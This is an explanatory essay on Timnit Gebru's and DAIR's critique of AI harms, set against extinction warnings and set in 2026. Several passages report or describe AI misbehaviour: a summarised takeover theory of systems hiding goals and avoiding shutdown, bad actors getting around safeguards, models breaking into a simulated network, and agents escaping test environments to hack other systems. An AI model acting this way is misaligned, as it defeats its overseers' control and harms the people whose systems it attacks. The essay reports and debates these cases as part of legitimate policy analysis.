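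Buolamwini and Gebru were also worried about police use of face recognition. They cited research showing that police face recognition networks covered at least 117 million Americans, and that police were more likely to stop African Americans and search for their faces. Unlike gender classification, face recognition matches a face to a particular person, so a better gender classifier does not prevent false matches. More accurate face recognition would also make unjust surveillance more effective. Hanna makes a similar point in Communications of the ACM, that even if people consent to help an algorithm recognise darker-skinned women, someone could still use it in racist or sexist ways.

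In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM pledged to stop developing facial recognition, and Microsoft and Amazon paused deployment, according to a caption from Science Borealis, a Canadian science blogging network. The audits had given critics their evidence, but the timing suggests that the protests influenced the companies at least as much. Specialised firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police.

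Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on a security video. By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. More have come to light since, and police forces still use the technology in 2026. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. Such a rule costs little and doesn't depend on better software, so police could probably have adopted it before anyone was wrongly arrested.

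### DAIR's projects and Te Hiku Media

DAIR's own projects have mostly documented harms. Raesetje Sefala, a DAIR research fellow, led a study of South African townships, the areas where apartheid governments forced Black people to live. She and her colleagues labelled the land in satellite images from 2006 to 2017 as wealthy neighbourhoods, poorer neighbourhoods, non-residential areas or vacant land. Researchers can use the resulting public dataset to track how segregation has changed since apartheid ended. It could also help a government decide where to put schools and clinics, but only if officials used it. Gebru says that work like this is very hard to publish in computer science, where a new algorithm earns more credit than a new dataset.

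The sociologist Milagros Miceli has studied data workers, who label the examples from which AI systems learn. In Bulgaria she found Syrian refugees working from English instructions, although most of them spoke Levantine Arabic. She later led the Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR launched in 2024 with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin. Data workers and content moderators from several countries investigated their own workplaces and presented their findings in reports, films and other forms. They described low pay, insecure contracts and psychological damage from disturbing material. The method follows DAIR's principle of starting with the people affected. The inquiry made a hidden harm public but did not prevent it, since the employers still set the pay.

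Gebru's favourite example of an alternative is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that is not part of DAIR. It collects recordings to help revive the Māori language and builds its own language tools. An American company asked to license the data, and Te Hiku refused because everything it does has to serve Māori people first. In Gebru's retelling, the organisation added, "You guys beat this language out of our grandparents". The refusal prevented the community from losing control of its data. Te Hiku has also shown that a small group can build useful AI with the consent of the people whose speech it uses.

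Te Hiku built its own computing cluster, a kind of small data centre, and Gebru said in Scientific American that DAIR has tried to adopt some of Te Hiku's practices. DAIR calculated that a cluster with a one-time cost of $400,000 would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. But cheaper computing doesn't remove the competition from large companies. When Meta announced a translation model for 200 languages, 55 of them African, investors told small African language companies that they might as well close. Gebru proposes a federation in which organisations such as Lesan, which works on Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP would share data and offer customers a single service. If it works, the federation would give people a choice of tools, but it wouldn't make the large models safer for those who keep using them.

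### How much is preventable?

"Its harms are preventable" can mean that people could prevent any one harm, or that they could prevent all of them. The first reading is quite plausible. Investigators can usually find something that would have stopped a particular car crash, such as a slower driver or a better junction, yet no country has stopped all crashes. Gender Shades supports only the first reading. Jason Millar also defends something like it when he calls today's harms "relatively tractable" and argues that fixing small failures would make large ones less likely, since disasters often begin when several small faults combine.

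Some harms appear only after release. A company can quickly test a chatbot's answers, but not how years of daily conversation affect a lonely teenager. Gebru told The Paper that she worries about addictive chatbots and children. Testing before release would catch some of the danger, but the company would also have to monitor the product after release and be ready to withdraw it.

Preventing harm can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Buolamwini and Gebru describe software that detected melanoma, a skin cancer, as accurately as experts, but note that without labels for skin type, nobody could measure how well it worked for different patients. Releasing it immediately could lead to missed cancers in darker-skinned patients, but waiting until the tests are complete could mean missed cancers among patients for whom it already works. A clinic could use it only for the skin types on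 which researchers have tested it, but that would mean the longest wait for the patients whom medicine has served worst.

The same problem affects developers. If documentation takes five people instead of one, OpenAI can hire them more easily than Ghana NLP can. A translation tool for two languages should need much less testing than a general model, so a sensible law would require less of it. A law that treated the two alike could destroy the alternatives that Gebru wants.

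Openly released models are probably the hardest case. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse and ban accounts, though this often fails. According to Millar, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that "bad actors" had repeatedly got around its safeguards, for purposes including cyberattacks and mass surveillance. When a company publishes the model itself, anyone can download a copy, remove the safeguards and run it on their own computers. The maker can't recall those copies, and holding it liable won't stop a stranger in another country from misusing one. Its best chance to prevent such misuse is before release, when it can still decide not to publish.

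## How does the statement differ from warnings that AI could end humanity?

DAIR and many people who fear that AI could kill everyone agree that dangerous models should be stopped before release. The two sides also agree on more than either usually admits. But Gebru has argued for years against those who fear extinction, because she thinks their fear is misplaced.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace them. The first research they cited was the "stochastic parrots" paper.

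Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied to the letter on DAIR's website within days. They wrote that the harms of AI come from what people and companies do with automated systems, and that the letter's powerful digital minds were imaginary. The harms they had in mind were AI companies exploiting workers and taking the work of writers and artists, and a few firms gaining power over everyone else. The letter's signatories feared a system that its makers could no longer control and that would threaten all of humanity, so they wanted to limit how powerful AI could become. Gebru and her co-authors wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and stop exploiting workers.

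These remedies address different harms. A limit on new models would not have protected Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested because of a much weaker system, and a labour law would do nothing about a model that copied itself out of a laboratory.

The signatories and their critics still agreed on more than the exchange suggests. The letter also mentions propaganda and lost jobs, and asks for companies to be liable for harm that their AI causes. Its signatories wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, which Gebru could have written herself. She and her co-authors agreed with some of the recommendations, but thought that hype and fearmongering overshadowed them. They also had some reason to distrust the signatories, since Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company the same year.

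Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Musk has a point if only the survival of the species counts, but his answer would be chilling to someone who judges a danger by how many people it is hurting now.

### The TESCREAL thesis

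Gebru and Torres tried to explain where this way of thinking comes from in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the journal First Monday published in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to surpass human limits, effective altruists look for the most efficient ways of doing good, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the acronym arose because people such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had links to all of these movements, and spelling out those links for each person was "unmanageable".

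Gebru said at the same event that she was mainly interested in eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. She and Torres argue that transhumanists inherited the ambition to create superior beings, and that the pursuit of AGI continues it. They say that people who expect AGI to bring utopia and people who expect it to kill everyone mostly belong to the same movements, and that both groups consider AGI the most important thing anyone could build, so it attracts funding.

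Critics of this thesis mostly object to its grouping of different movements. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh wrote in 2023 that the acronym encouraged a kind of conspiracy theory and ignored transhumanists on the political left. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine Asterisk in 2024 that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about a great deal. Many effective altruists, for instance, spend their money on malaria nets and have little interest in AGI.

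The thesis is stronger as a history of who funded what. Gebru pointed out to The Paper that Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, also funds people who evaluate AI companies. But that history doesn't show whether a very capable system could escape control, because people whose ideas have ugly origins can still make correct predictions. Some people who predict a loss of control also don't fit the bundle well. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, spent his career building neural networks, won a Nobel prize for it, and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

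### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC. Within days Altman, Amodei and Musk were calling for slower development.

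Gebru thinks such warnings contain a coded message. She told Duran that the companies are telling everyone AI will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She told The Paper that a chief executive who worries aloud about the power of his models is really asking the government to keep them from his rivals and to leave his own company alone. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump praised America's "very big lead" when Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and others signed the voluntary standards at the White House.

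The White House standards fit part of Gebru's account, since an industry that wanted to avoid binding rules would welcome voluntary ones. But regulatory capture often works through strict rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, and no company is required to follow these standards. If strict and weak rules both count as evidence of capture, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

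She also said in both interviews that the companies were using safety as an excuse for not going public. Two weeks after the second interview appeared, Anthropic went public and raised about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. So she was wrong about Anthropic on this point, although the sale suggests that talk of extinction does not frighten investors much.

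Several writers made related arguments that autumn, and some were more careful about attributing motives. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) thinks it is a waste of time to speculate about what the executives believe. She is more concerned that talk of existential risk gives them "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing known harms. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

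In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball objects to the deference that journalists showed. He notes that Coxon was a junior researcher repeating a warning that Bostrom had published in 2014, yet hardly anyone asked where the claim came from. People assumed that those who make the technology must know best. Ball blames the industry for cultivating a myth of men so clever that ordinary people cannot understand their inventions, and for treating technical progress almost as a law of nature. DAIR makes a similar objection when it denies that AI is inevitable.

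Richard Seymour examines the theory most closely, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). In his rough summary, a system could become very capable without becoming ethical, and training might give it a goal nobody intended. It would then have a reason to hide that goal, avoid being switched off and gather resources until it was strong enough to act against people. Seymour replies that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may find it useful to describe a model as if it wanted something, but he says the theory treats this description as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

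He is right that the theory needs evidence for that last step, but his objection is less reassuring than it seems. A chess program has no desires and still beats nearly everyone who plays it. If a system reliably behaves as if it were avoiding shutdown, engineers trying to shut it down face much the same problem whether or not it has an inner life.

Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He thinks the risk is their reason to build AI, because they expect less scrupulous people to build it if they don't. This is the race argument again, and Gebru's criticism of it is strongest against companies that say their product might kill everyone and keep making it.

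### People who want AI stopped

Many people who fear extinction also reject that reasoning. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace complained that people worried about AI had hardly considered slowing it down, partly because they took its progress for granted. She listed valuable technologies that societies had held back, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and some vaccine research. She also questioned whether AI developers are in an ordinary arms race, in which the winner gets something worth having. If the winner's machine would kill the winner too, even a selfish competitor has no reason to race, so competitors may be racing partly because they misunderstand their own interests.

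Grace's essay attacks the idea of inevitability more directly than most of DAIR's publications do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also reject that idea in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the "if" in its title suggests. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement lists extinction among its concerns, but also the loss of livelihoods, civil liberties and human dignity, and it welcomes useful AI tools. DAIR would surely define the problem differently, but a world with small, well-tested tools and no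 superintelligence is not far from the one Gebru describes.

Her own objection to slowing down, she told The Paper, is that the phrase "slowing AI" assumes everyone is just travelling too fast along a single road, when many small organisations could be building different things for particular tasks. She does support leaving enough time for thorough testing. Her objection works well against Amodei, who wants to reach powerful AI more carefully, but less well against a ban, which would close that road and leave the others open.

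Writers on the left were also divided. Klare's (2026) *How AI Could Kill Us All*, published in The Nation, mapped possible pathways to human extinction. The same magazine distributes podcasts in which Gebru criticises AI hype. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why ruthless private companies should have such power over the future, a question that connects the two kinds of criticism.

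### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Gebru told The Paper that the extinction story has pushed aside discussion of data centres' effects on water, stolen writing and art, and models too faulty to release. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how much various risks worried them.

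The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about discrimination.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the people Gebru has in mind. A survey participant can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but a legislative committee has limited time for hearings, a foundation has limited money, and an editor who puts Coxon on the front page has to leave something else off it. To find out whether attention to one risk displaces attention to others, researchers would have to follow bills, grants and news coverage over time. The experiments also measured the effect of only a few headlines, whereas Gebru is describing a story that powerful people have told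 for over a decade.

The November votes on data centres are a rough test, outside the laboratory, of whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. About two months after the warnings filled the news, voters sided against the industry nearly everywhere. If the executives hoped to distract those voters, they failed. But the votes can't show what would have happened without the warnings, and it is harder to distract people from a neighbour's noisy generator than from a biased hiring program.

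Gebru's September interview with WIRED drew replies from the journalist Kelsey Piper, the writer Andy Masley and Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher. Turner says that he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, which Gebru also opposes, and that he still ranks extinction as the greater risk. His example counts against any strong claim that the two concerns compete, though one person's career can't show whether they compete in parliaments.

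The complaint seems more promising when it focuses on misplaced trust, which can do harm whether or not anyone is distracted. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care, and has made people unfamiliar with it more likely to accept its mistakes. Gebru said the same about the false report that nearly led a US naval patrol to board a merchant ship. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has argued that optimistic claims can be a distraction too, such as the promotion of large models as a turning point for science. If exaggeration is the problem, promises that AI will cure every disease may do as much damage as warnings that it will end humanity.

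### Faulty systems that can do a great deal

This all depends on how much AI's abilities are exaggerated. Gebru complained to Democracy Now! that technology leaders talk up superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". She told The Paper that chatbots are still stochastic parrots, because developers have added a lot to the early models without changing how they fundamentally work. On this view, nobody should rely on a chatbot even when it happens to be right.

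The models are still faulty. In a test NPR reported in November 2026, seven chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to 14 percent of questions about how to vote. But they can do things that very few people can. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

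When The Paper asked about former AI company employees who say models may have acquired real understanding, Gebru said she discounts whatever people from these companies say. She wants the companies to publish their data and code and give other academics time to check them. That is a reasonable demand, and OpenAI's proof meets it unusually well. OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust the company. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners agreed that AI can now solve major mathematical problems, even as they argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that AI companies are harming the field by using its famous problems as benchmarks.

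The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody had planted a way in, and the models found one through original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded.

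Results like these make the charge of hype much harder to sustain, because hype means claiming that a product can do more than it can. Gebru could still be right that the models don't understand what they produce. But if a system can prove famous conjectures without understanding them, its lack of understanding is little guide to what else it can do, including what harm it can do. These results don't make extinction likely. Breaking into an undefended network is far easier than defeating humanity, and a proof has a definite standard of correctness that most human affairs lack. But the results do mean that Gebru's remark to Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist" is no longer much of an answer to someone worried about next year's models.

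Gebru's claim about responsibility doesn't depend on the models being weak. If anything, it becomes more urgent as they improve, because a laboratory has a greater duty to isolate a model it is testing if that model can break into hardened networks. Someone who thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face were frighteningly capable has even more reason to ask, as she did, why OpenAI had not contained them.

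On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, so admitting to a loss of control has not obviously helped them avoid scrutiny. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research.
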